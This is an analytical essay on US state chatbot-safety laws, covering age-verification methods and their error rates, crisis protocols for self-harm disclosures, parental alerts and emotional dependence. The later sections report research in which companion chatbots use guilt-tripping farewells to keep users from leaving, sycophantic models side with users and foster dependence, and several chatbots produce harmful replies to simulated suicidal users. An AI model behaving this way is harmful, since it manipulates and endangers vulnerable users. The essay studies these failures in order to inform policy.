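Facial estimation software, trained on photographs of people of known age, predicts a user's age from a selfie. It often asks the user to move first, to check that a live person is in front of the camera. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs in 2024. The best average error on a set of visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in 2014, and errors were usually larger for women's faces. An error of three years matters little for a 45-year-old, but it makes the method weak at telling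 a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. An operator can compensate by accepting only people who look at least 21 or 25, and then needs another method for most adults below that age.

Checking identity documents is more precise. The operator, or a company it hires, compares the photograph on a passport or driving licence with a live picture of the user. This method fails when a child borrows a document from a similar-looking sibling, and it excludes adults who have no document. It also creates records that criminals want. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained identity photographs of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled age appeals.

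A zero-knowledge proof can show that a user is an adult without giving the operator an identity document. An agency that has checked a woman's date of birth puts a digitally signed credential on her phone. When a chatbot's operator needs to confirm that she is an adult, her phone calculates a proof that it holds a valid credential with a birth date at least 18 years ago. The operator can check the proof without learning her name or date of birth. The method depends on an agency having issued the credential, which usually requires documents, and on the phone's owner being the person using it.

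Operators can also predict age from behaviour. The software looks for patterns that separate known minors from known adults, such as the subjects they discuss, their vocabulary and the hours at which they log in. Users do not have to do anything, but the estimate is weakest in a first conversation and can improve as they keep talking. Parents and teachers can also be hard to distinguish from minors because they often discuss the same things. A father who asks for help with eighth-grade algebra every evening produces much of the same evidence as an eighth-grader. Colorado's draft addresses this by listing, as one sign of a minor, that the user consistently takes the child's role when describing exchanges with a parent.

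None of these methods is good enough alone. The most sensible arrangement is for operators to start with the signals they already have and request a selfie, proof or document only when those signals conflict or leave real doubt. Colorado's draft leans toward this approach by requiring operators to reassess their estimates as new evidence arrives, although it requires only that accuracy be in line with industry rates and sets no maximum error.

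### Choosing between two kinds of mistake

A predictor normally gives each user a score, and the operator chooses the minimum score for treating someone as a minor. In a hypothetical service with 1,000,000 users, 10% are minors. The predictor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults.

The predictor therefore flags 90,000 of the 100,000 minors. It also flags 45,000 of the 900,000 adults, so a third of the 135,000 people it flags are adults. This share is high even though the predictor flags only 5% of adults, because there are nine times as many adults as minors. On a service of the same size where only 2% of users were minors, it would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three-quarters of those flagged would be adults.

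The operator can flag users on weaker or stronger evidence. The first and last rows below use invented but plausible rates.

| Evidence needed to flag a user | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults' share of those flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak (97% of minors, 15% of adults) | 97,000 | 3,000 | 135,000 | 58% |
| Moderate (90% of minors, 5% of adults) | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
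| Strong (75% of minors, 1% of adults) | 75,000 | 25,000 | 9,000 | 11% |

An operator that requires moderate instead of strong evidence that a user is a minor protects 15,000 more minors and restricts 36,000 more adults, or about two adults for each extra minor. Moving from moderate to weak evidence protects another 7,000 minors and restricts another 90,000 adults, or about thirteen for each extra minor. The ratio rises because the last few minors to be identified are those who write and behave most like adults.

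Whether thirteen is too many depends on what happens to the adults who are flagged. Most people would say it is if a flag closes the account. If the flag switches off romantic role-play until the user takes a selfie, it is much easier to defend, especially as some of those 7,000 minors may be in danger.

Appeals also create errors. Suppose 80% of the 45,000 flagged adults prove their age within a few minutes, and the other 9,000 refuse, fail or give up. If 5% of the 90,000 flagged minors also pass the age check, perhaps by using an older brother's face, another 4,500 minors receive the adult version, which raises the total missed from 10,000 to 14,500. An operator that reports only its predictor's accuracy omits the 4,500 minors who passed on appeal.

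### Exclude, separate or protect everyone

**Excluding minors** reduces legal duties the most. In California, an operator that does not allow children avoids the risk assessments, parental controls and audits that Adam's Law requires. It still has to determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, and SB 243's crisis protocol still applies to its adult users.

Character.AI banned open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025, before any law required it to. In the weeks before the ban took effect, it limited these users to two hours a day and planned to reduce the limit gradually. Teenagers could still use the site to make videos and stories. To identify minors, the company combined its own age model with outside verification tools. The ban did not end the company's legal troubles, because it could not undo the harm its product had allegedly already caused.

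Exclusion also makes each error more serious. A teenager who loses a character she has talked to for months has a strong reason to get past the check, and if she succeeds, she gets a product designed for adults. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor loses the product altogether.

If a company gives suspected minors a separate version for teenagers, adults mistaken for minors can still use the assistant while they appeal. OpenAI announced this approach for ChatGPT in September 2025 and began introducing age prediction in January 2026. Its software estimates age from how long an account has existed, when the person uses it, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. If the software predicts that the user is a minor, or the result is uncertain, ChatGPT restricts subjects such as graphic violence, sexual role-play and extreme dieting. Adults can lift these restrictions by verifying their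 age through an outside company, Persona.

OpenAI postponed a planned adult-content mode in December 2025 while it improved its age predictor. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had classified about 12% of minors as adults, slightly worse than the 10% in the example above. That figure describes an earlier stage of the system. It is also hard to judge without knowing how many adults the system flagged as minors, since OpenAI could bring the miss rate close to zero by flagging enough adults.

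Identifying minors is useful only if the version they get protects them from the most important risks. A version for teenagers that mainly blocks certain subjects would fall short of New York's law, which bans flattery and reusing personal details that users shared earlier.

**Giving everyone the protected version** avoids most of these errors, because a minor whom the operator fails to identify is still protected. It suits a homework helper or a small operator that does not want to handle identity data, but it suits a companion app badly. Under this option in California, the defaults that switch off memory and limit use to two hours a day stay in place for each user until the operator actually knows that the person is not a child. A lonely 70-year-old would have to establish her age before the chatbot could remember what she had told it in earlier conversations.

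New York's law prohibits providing certain features without an age check, so an operator that offers those features to nobody can skip the check. But Colorado requires operators to estimate users' ages even if they withhold those features from everyone.

For a general-purpose assistant with many users of all ages, the best of the three options is probably for the operator to give anyone it is unsure about a separate version that adults can quickly leave. Exclusion makes more sense for a product that depends on romance or sexual role-play, since a version without them would be a different product.

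### Surveillance, anonymity and missing documents

Age checks affect many adults who have given no reason to be checked. Ambrose (2026) opposes checking all users for this reason in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by a technology policy institute. Ambrose wants Congress to require an optional "child flag" that parents could set once on each device, so apps would not have to collect more identifying information. The trade group NetChoice (2026) also asked Colorado for practical methods that protect privacy and free expression. Adults may have a constitutional right to use a lawful chatbot without age checks.

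An optional flag is the least intrusive of these proposals. It would work well for a child whose parents switch it on, but it would do nothing for a teenager who set up her own phone, and children whose parents take little interest in their devices may need protection most. California's signal is a reasonable compromise because it gives every account an age bracket without sending the operator a name, document or exact birthday. Its weakness is that no one verifies the age used to set the bracket.

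The statutes address fears of surveillance mainly by limiting what operators can do with the evidence of age they collect. The clearest example is New York, which requires operators to delete it immediately. Georgia bans the sale of age-check data and limits its storage to 24 hours, but also allows "another specified time if permitted by law, whichever is longer", which could weaken the limit considerably. Prompt deletion is a good safeguard against incidents like the one at Discord, because hackers cannot steal deleted passport scans, but it works only if contractors delete their copies too.

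Deleting data protects privacy less when operators predict age from behaviour. Colorado's draft tells operators to collect only what an age check needs, but also to keep reassessing users from their conversations, behaviour and payment methods. An operator can delete a selfie after a minute, but reassessing a user for years requires repeatedly analysing what she writes. For adults who confide in a chatbot, this may be more intrusive than showing a document once, even if they never notice it.

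Anonymity matters most to people who could be harmed if they were identified, such as a man asking about his drinking or a woman planning to leave a violent husband. Zero-knowledge proofs would let both prove their age without revealing their identity to the operator, and Colorado's draft lists them among the accepted methods. In New York, at least one method must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator.

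The word "or" in New York's rule leaves a gap for people without documents. An operator could offer a direct passport scan and an anonymous check by an outside company that also asks for a passport, and appear to satisfy the rule. An adult with no passport or driving licence would have no way to pass. Colorado's draft is better because it forbids operators from making government identification the only method. New York's attorney general could close the gap with regulations requiring at least one method that needs no document at any stage.

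## Recognising and answering a self-harm disclosure

Many of the protections in these laws depend on a user's age, but the crisis protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm usually covers adults as well as children.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (Çelebi, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, 2025). NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still relied on the same data almost a year later.

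The estimate leaves out people who only hint. Suppose a 16-year-old is using a general-purpose assistant for a history essay. She apologises for being slow and says she has barely slept for weeks. Later she mentions that she has stopped having lunch with her friends, and then that she can't see the point of planning for next year. After an hour she asks for help with a short story in which a girl writes goodbye letters to her family. A protocol has to cover hints like these as well as explicit statements that a user wants to die.

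### The steps of a protocol

The first step is detection. New York requires "reasonable efforts", while the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires "evidence-based methods" for detecting suicidal or self-harm "ideation or intent". Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) suggests that the word "intent" may oblige operators to look for signs that a user is about to act, as well as signs of distress. Washington requires only "reasonable methods" but includes eating disorders. A mention of skipped lunches could be a sign of an eating disorder or ordinary talk about health, and Gluck thinks operators may struggle to tell the two apart.

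Next the operator has to judge how serious the danger is. Clinicians have a rough guide from a working group convened by the American Association of Suicidology, which separated acute warning signs, such as threatening suicide or looking for a way to do it, from broader signs such as hopelessness, withdrawal and changes in sleep. Acute signs call for immediate help, and broader signs call for contacting a mental health professional. The girl has shown several broader signs and made one ambiguous request that might be an acute sign.

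But clinicians' risk ratings predict suicide poorly. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. An operator should therefore be wary of withholding help from someone because its software rated her as low risk. The laws avoid this problem for the basic referral, because any expression of suicidal thoughts or self-harm triggers it, however mild.

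The third step is the reply. Oregon requires the protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and Washington also covers content that describes how to do it. California's clumsier wording requires a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", which a cautious operator might read as a reason to block the whole subject. The legislature presumably did not intend to stop chatbots from discussing a friend's funeral.

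The next step is a referral, which in the United States is usually to 988, the national suicide and crisis lifeline. Oregon requires the chatbot to supply contact details and a link, and lets it offer users under 25 a youth line instead, where trained peers answer. Lines for Life, a non-profit that runs one of these services, championed the law, according to its *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens*. The organisation has an obvious interest in the rule, but a 16-year-old may also find another teenager easier to talk to.

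Most of the statutes stop at the referral, but Oregon's also covers users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts afterwards. For these users, the operator must have used "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what additional intervention the chatbot provides. Gluck points out that the law leaves "additional intervention" undefined. If the girl answers that nobody on a helpline could understand, a chatbot that only repeats the number probably meets New York's minimum but not Oregon's. A better reply would ask whether she is in danger now and whether anyone is at home, and offer to help her work out what to tell that person. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado and Georgia also require escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis, but without Oregon's reference to clinical practice.

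| Law | What triggers the protocol | Minimum referral | Further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | A crisis service such as 988 | None specified |
| California, SB 243 | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | A crisis service, such as a hotline or text line | None specified |
| Washington, HB 2225 | The same, including eating disorders | A hotline or text line | None specified |
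| Oregon, SB 1546 | Thoughts or intent of suicide or self-harm | 988, or a youth line for users under 25 | Additional intervention based on clinical best practice |
| California, Adam's Law (children) | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Support within the chatbot and a clear referral | For an imminent threat, an alert to a linked parent or a direct route to a crisis line |

A California bill, AB 1988, would require operators to judge whether a message is a "credible crisis expression" from its context, not from keywords alone (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1988*, 2026). After the first such expression, the user would receive a warning and details of the 988 crisis line. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a staff member had read the conversation and decided what to do. The bill reached the state Senate in May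 2026 (CalMatters, 2026).

### Why a filter on single messages fails

The simplest way to comply is to scan each message for suicidal language and show a crisis line when a message scores above a set threshold. This works for a man who types that he wants to die, but it would probably miss a girl at risk whose messages don't look alarming individually.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much information is lost when a filter checks each message separately. Suppose 0.15% of users are at risk, and each of five remarks is three times as common among them as among everyone else. After one remark, the chance that the speaker is at risk is only about 0.45%, too low for any sensible operator to act on. After all five, it is about 27%. Real warning signs overlap (people who sleep badly often eat badly too), so the true figure would be lower, but the filter's estimate would stay near 0.45% however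 many of the remarks the user made.

People often leave out some of what worries them. In one study of 35 British GP consultations, only four patients raised everything they had meant to discuss, and worries about a possible diagnosis were often among the things left out. Models often respond poorly to hints. In one experiment that Peart and colleagues review, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. In another, researchers gave three assistants the same user messages in different arrangements. The assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when the messages were combined into one prompt, 50.0% when they were sent as a five-turn conversation, and 41.7% when each was sent separately. The combined prompt also told the assistants to consider everything the user had said, so the arrangement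 may not explain the whole gap.

With fiction, the request alone doesn't show whether the girl's goodbye letters are coursework or a rehearsal. An operator that treats every dark story as a confession will annoy many writers, but exempting fiction gives users an easy way around the protocol, as OpenAI says Adam Raine found. The girl's earlier remarks about sleep and friends make this story worrying, so the software again has to read the story and those remarks together.

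Chatbots handle self-harm disclosures less reliably in long conversations, as OpenAI has acknowledged. Researchers who inserted suicidal statements into real therapy transcripts found that models flagged them less reliably when they appeared later in the conversation. One likely reason is that a model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so a short safety instruction at the start has less influence after hundreds of messages of affectionate role-play.

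An operator can deal with much of this by running a second program outside the conversation that rereads the recent messages as a whole, keeps a running estimate of risk, and takes over when the estimate crosses a threshold. Because the program is separate, the character the user has been talking to cannot stop it from intervening. The program can also carry a warning from one day's conversation to the next. Adam's Law switches off persistent memory for children by default, but the text on GovBuddy excludes from that rule "information necessary to ensure the child's safety", so privacy is not a good reason to discard a warning that a child was suicidal the day before.

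### How chatbots perform in tests

The most direct comparison of companion apps with general assistants appeared in October 2026. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play six suicidal people, including a teenage boy, a teenage girl and an elderly widow. It played each person at two stages, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with an explicit plan. The simulated users talked to Replika, three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a therapist and a bully) and four general assistants (Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5). Ten conversations for each combination of person, stage and chatbot made 960 in total, each 20 turns long.

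A second model, GPT-5.4, then labelled every reply. It looked for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating harmful beliefs or standing in for professional care, and seven protective ones, such as listening without judgement or encouraging contact with other people. Liao and colleagues counted a conversation as seriously harmful if it contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour. By that measure:

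- the Character.AI therapist failed in 92.5% of conversations, the bully in 86.7% and the best friend in 85.0%;
- Replika failed in 76.7%;
- Grok failed in 82.5%, Gemini in 35.8%, GPT-5.5 in 16.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 10.0%.

The companion apps' crisis referral rate was 5.4%, against 82.9% for the general assistants, even though a referral needs only a link and a sentence. Every American chatbot law requires such referrals, but the simulated users were Singaporean, so this does not prove that either company broke an American law.

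A chatbot could recognise the danger and still respond harmfully. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations but still produced a great deal of harmful material. It also did worse when the danger was greater, with at least five harmful behaviours in 65% of conversations where users had no plan and 100% where they did. For GPT-5.5, that share fell from 23.3% to 10.0%. The Character.AI characters fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17% to 28% once the user had a plan.

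These numbers may contain errors. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but that doesn't show that GPT-5.4 applied them correctly to the transcripts. Only two-thirds of the experts agreed with the original definition of standing in for professional care, and Liao and colleagues revised it. GPT-5.4, the judge, also comes from OpenAI, which made one of the models tested. I would be surprised if such errors explained a gap between 10% and 90%, but they could easily change the ranking of products with similar scores.

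Peart and colleagues tested the harder case, in which nobody announces a crisis. With three community mental health support workers in London, they wrote nine scenarios covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for everyday help over 21 messages and drops five worrying remarks. The depressed user, for example, mentions poor sleep, little appetite and avoiding people. The researchers put all five remarks in the last message or spread them through the conversation, and changed almost nothing else. Two of the support workers set the reply they would expect, from a gentle suggestion of support to putting the task aside. Across more than 7,400 conversations, the six models met that standard at these rates:

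| Model | Remarks in one message | Remarks spread out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers barely changed their expectations when the remarks were spread out, so the models' weaker responses were not justified. The workers' standard was demanding, though. GPT-5.5 still suggested some kind of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but usually less firmly than they wanted. A Claude model graded the replies and might have favoured the other Claude models, but its grades closely matched those of a researcher who scored 80 replies without knowing how the remarks had been arranged. The tests also used models without the system prompt and filters that a finished product adds, which could make it safer or, in a companion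 app, much less safe.

Both studies tested GPT-5.5. It was among the safest systems when simulated users talked openly about suicide, but it almost never met the support workers' standard when distress came up only in passing. An operator that tests only open disclosures would wrongly conclude that its protocol works.

Companies' own results mostly cover the easier case. According to Çelebi, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 scored 91% in its crisis-response tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for an earlier model. These are real improvements, but a parent can learn little from either figure about how a chatbot would respond to the girl with the history essay.

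### Most of the people a detector flags are not at risk

Even a good detector can wrongly flag more users than it correctly flags, because so few users are at risk. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users and 0.15% of them are at risk, the share in OpenAI's estimate. A detector that catches 90% of those 1,500 users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 users who are at risk and 9,985 who are not.

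| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 people flagged, or 12%, are at risk. This is the same effect as with age prediction, but much stronger, because people at risk are much rarer than minors. In general, if *p* is the share of users at risk, *s* the share of them the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of flagged users who are at risk is *ps* / (*ps* + *f*(1 − *p*)). For half the flags to be correct here, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.14%.

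Showing a hotline message is acceptable even when only 12% of the people who see it are at risk. Nearly 10,000 people see a few lines they did not need, though some of them will be unhappy enough to be glad of it. The other 1,350 are at risk and see a way to reach help. The operator could reasonably lower its threshold further, since reaching some of the 150 at-risk people it misses matters more than avoiding some extra irritation.

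Alerting parents is harder to defend. If the operator did so for every flag, about seven times in eight it would wrongly tell a family that a child might be suicidal. Some parents would take the phone away or read everything on it, and many would stop believing the alerts after a second false alarm. Sending the police is even harder to defend, because an unexpected visit can frighten or endanger the person they have come to help.

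The obvious remedy is to have trained staff check every flagged conversation. Suppose they read all 11,335, confirm 90% of the people who are at risk and wrongly confirm 5% of the others. They would pass on 1,215 real cases and about 500 false ones, so 71% of the alerts would be right. But they would dismiss 135 people who were at risk, bringing the total missed to 285. At five minutes a conversation, the work would take about 24 full-time staff. A service with 800 million users and the same rates would need nearly 19,000.

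A more forceful response should therefore require stronger evidence. A weak signal can be enough for the hotline message, while an alert should require strong evidence of imminent danger and, where possible, a person's judgement. Despite the calculation, alerts may still be justified when a message is far more explicit than one with a borderline score. The California committee's list of cases includes a 26-year-old in Florida who told ChatGPT about the concrete steps he was taking to end his life. Nobody alerted the authorities, and he died.

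### Whether a referral ends a helpful conversation

Someone who has finally disclosed self-harm, even to a chatbot, may feel shut out if the reply is a block of standard text. Peart and colleagues cite psychiatrists who make a similar criticism of their own profession, arguing that its focus on predicting suicide distracts from engaging with the patient. In another study, women stopped seeking help after doctors responded dismissively.

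Some evidence also suggests that the conversations help. In a survey for the charity Mental Health UK, 20% of people who used chatbots for their mental health said these had helped them avoid a potential crisis. In the same survey, 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. Because these are users' own accounts, they can't establish how often chatbots helped or harmed, but they are a reason not to assume that ending the conversation is always safe.

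Crisis workers reply that a chatbot is a poor substitute for a person in a crisis. Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, which runs crisis services and sponsors AB 1988, argues that timely human intervention can reduce the risk of harm, often within minutes. Staff at the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, recommended supporting the bill (*Bill Analysis*, 2026).

The two sides disagree less about referrals than about whether a chatbot should stop talking after making one. No state law in the table above requires it to stop once it has given the crisis number, and Adam's Law calls for support within the service as well as a referral. In one conversation from the Singapore study, a general assistant gave local crisis contacts and also kept talking with the user. It acknowledged the risk, asked about immediate intent and discussed the user's concern for family,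 without making a harmful remark.

AB 1988's pause is harder to justify. The bill tries to soften it by requiring a nonjudgemental message and barring operators from describing the pause as a punishment. But the chatbot must stay paused until a staff member has read the conversation, and the committee's summary mentions no deadline. That could leave someone in the middle of the night with neither the chatbot nor a person to talk to. It would serve the bill's purpose better to keep a tightly restricted version available during the wait, one that drops the persona and helps the user reach a person.

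Clinicians disagree about how a chatbot should answer a self-harm disclosure. When three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies, their ratings agreed poorly because some put safety first while others prioritised engagement or cultural context. Oregon's reference to "clinical best practices" will therefore leave operators some room to choose, and they would be wise to record which experts they consulted and why they followed their advice.

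### Alerting a parent or someone else

From 1 July 2027, when an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, Adam's Law also requires it to do at least one of two things. If the child's account is linked to a parent's, the operator can notify the parent as soon as practicable, provided this does not risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child it is doing so. Or it can give the child a direct connection to 988 or an equivalent helpline from within the service or through the device.

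This is much less strict than the 12-hour alert in the bill's earlier drafts. The legislature was right to narrow the alert, because requiring one for any substantial risk would produce many false alarms. But many operators will probably choose the helpline every time, since it works without a linked account and spares them from judging a family they know little about. The helpline only works if the child uses it, while an alert to a parent can bring someone to her even if she ignores every link.

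Operators have not yet shown that their alerts are reliable. When Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's version for teenagers in October 2026, 450 prompts triggered two parental alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Only prompts that show serious danger should trigger an alert, so two in 450 is not a miss rate. The group nevertheless rated the product an unacceptable risk, as Bonifacic reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026).

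Even a reliable alert may make teenagers more guarded. In one experiment, people who believed a virtual interviewer was fully automated reported less fear of opening up than people who believed they were talking to a person. Part of a chatbot's appeal is that it will not tell anyone. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. If she had expected an alert, she might not have told ChatGPT either.

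Her death is also the best reply to this objection, because secrecy did not save her. The evidence does support being honest about the limits of confidentiality, as therapists usually are. Adam's Law requires operators to tell children with linked accounts beforehand that a parent may hear about a risk to their safety. Some children will hold back after reading that. The alternative is to let them believe the conversation is private and then break that trust by telling a parent when they are in crisis.

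The hardest objection to telling parents concerns children whose parents are part of the danger. A boy may be suicidal because his father beats him, or because he is gay and expects his family to throw him out. The law's exception covers such cases only if the operator can spot them, and the conversation may give no clue. In a study of domestic abuse, some women had disclosed the abuse only after someone noticed a problem and asked. An operator should therefore have the chatbot ask whether it is safe to tell a parent, and should not assume it is safe if the child doesn't answer.

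If an operator knows from a child's conversations that the child has seriously self-harmed, the statute also requires it to notify a parent "if practicable" and preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years. This later notification duty does not repeat the exception for a dangerous home. A court might read the exception into it, but the legislature would do better to add it explicitly.

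Letting users choose who is alerted avoids much of the difficulty. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that connects a user at risk with someone she has named. NPR found that it may be hard to set up in the middle of a crisis, which is when many people would first think of it. Operators could offer such a feature when a user opens an account, and a teenager might name an aunt or a school counsellor. The alert need only contain a request to check on the user, not what she wrote.

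## Limiting emotional dependence

Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that the user finds hard to reduce or that displaces other people. It can grow for months without the user writing anything that would trigger a crisis protocol, so legislators have written rules about the features they believe cause it, such as claiming affection for users and remembering what they confide. The evidence supports some of these rules much better than others.

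### How design can foster dependence

Several design choices helped keep the 15-year-old in the earlier example up for another hour after her chatbot mentioned the friends who had dropped her. The chatbot was available at bedtime, when a friend might have been asleep, and it never needed her to listen in return. If its developer had trained it on users' approval, it probably agreed that her friends had behaved badly, which feels better than hearing a sister ask what she had said to them first. Its memory let it return to the subject. If she had put the phone down, a notification could have brought her back.

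*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) describes three properties that make a chatbot seem to return a user's affection. The chatbot responds to what the user has just said, appears to share a past with her, and seems to be a particular individual. The operator shapes all three through training, memory and persona.

A chatbot that claims to have feelings also gives users a sense of duty, because leaving one that says it is lonely feels unkind. Knowing that the chatbot is software gives limited protection. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent language, and argues that people may respond as if the mind were there even when they know it is software. Reminding users every three hours that the chatbot is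 AI is worthwhile, but unlikely to prevent attachment.

Some operators also use game-like rewards. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act bars operators from giving minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase their chatbot use, and the Colorado Department of Law's *ADMT Chatbot Act Rulemaking* (2026) would extend the ban to login streaks, badges and prize wheels.

### Attachment, heavy use and harm

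A boy may be fond of a character he talks to for ten minutes a week, and a girl may use an assistant for three hours of coursework a day without becoming attached to it. The chatbot has harmed them only if they have lost something because of it, such as sleep, friends or the ability to stop when they want to.

Research often blurs the line between attachment and harmful dependence. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for six signs of behavioural addiction in forum posts. One sign in the original model is tolerance, which means needing more of something to get the same effect. They renamed it "attachment to chatbot", so a post about loving a chatbot could count as a sign of addiction even if the writer's use never increased. Campaigners similarly blur the two. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, a fact sheet supporting the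 New York bill, cites a finding that one in three teenagers find AI companions as satisfying as real-life friends, which is a reason to look for harm but not a measure of it.

A better approach is to ask whether chatbot use has bad consequences, is hard for the user to control or displaces things she values. Namvarpour and colleagues take this approach from research on other technologies.

### What randomised trials have found

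Randomized trials give the strongest evidence about cause because researchers randomly assign participants to different chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports the best-known trial, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

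Assigning people to voice or text, and to personal or open-ended conversations, made fairly little difference. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. People assigned to personal conversations ended slightly lonelier than those free to talk about anything, yet tended to be less dependent. This fits poorly with the theory that intimate subjects create dependence.

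The result that attracted most attention was that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever version they had. But participants chose how long to spend, so lonelier people may have talked to it more. On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month and also socialised less. Since every group used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

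A larger trial varied how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with the user, the feature that legislators care most about. Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 3,532 adults and adjusted a model's internal workings to increase or decrease this behavior. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. Over a month, people enjoyed the conversations less but still wanted them, and their psychological and social health did not detectably improve. This is the best evidence that an operator can create attachment by design. It is weaker evidence of harm, because a lack of improvement does not mean that participants got worse.

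De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to a companion chatbot eased adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. However, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks, and found that chatting had no significant effect on their social health or relationships.

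These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a conversation can make someone feel better for an evening without changing how lonely they are a month later. A null result from ten minutes of use a day is also weak evidence about a teenager who talks to a chatbot until two in the morning.

All of these trials enrolled adults. Adolescents may be more susceptible because they are still learning how friendships work, but they may also lose interest sooner. In its analysis of a companion bill to SB 1119, the California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that the full effects on children are unknown, but cited studies that describe the products as addictive. Legislators have acted before the evidence is conclusive, which is defensible for features that are easy to remove and do children little good.

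### Goodbyes and flattery in experiments

The feature with the clearest evidence against it is the chatbot's plea for the user not to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six companion apps. In 37% of them, the chatbot replied with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or writing as if it were physically holding them back. One app, designed for wellbeing, never did this, so a companion app can evidently work without these tactics.

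The researchers tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults. Compared with a neutral farewell, the tactics increased what people did after saying goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, but enjoyment did not, and some people stayed only to object. The tactics also made users more likely to say they would quit the app. The experiments measured behavior over minutes, so they do not prove that the tactics lead to dependence. However, nobody has identified a benefit to users that would justify the tactics.

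Companies find sycophancy harder to give up because users like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies more highly and were more inclined to use it again. Such a chatbot could harm the girl whose friends have dropped her by always taking her side, which makes a reconciliation less likely and the chatbot more attractive.

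### What teenagers and forum users report

Researchers rely on people's own accounts to learn what a year-long attachment is like, because experiments cannot show this. Namvarpour and colleagues narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities to 3,930 that seemed relevant to teenagers, and drew 17,053 quotations from them. The people posting valued chatbots for comfort, recognition and rehearsing difficult conversations, but they also described neglecting schoolwork, replacing friends and being unable to stop. Many who knew that the chatbot was artificial still felt guilt towards it or grief when it changed.

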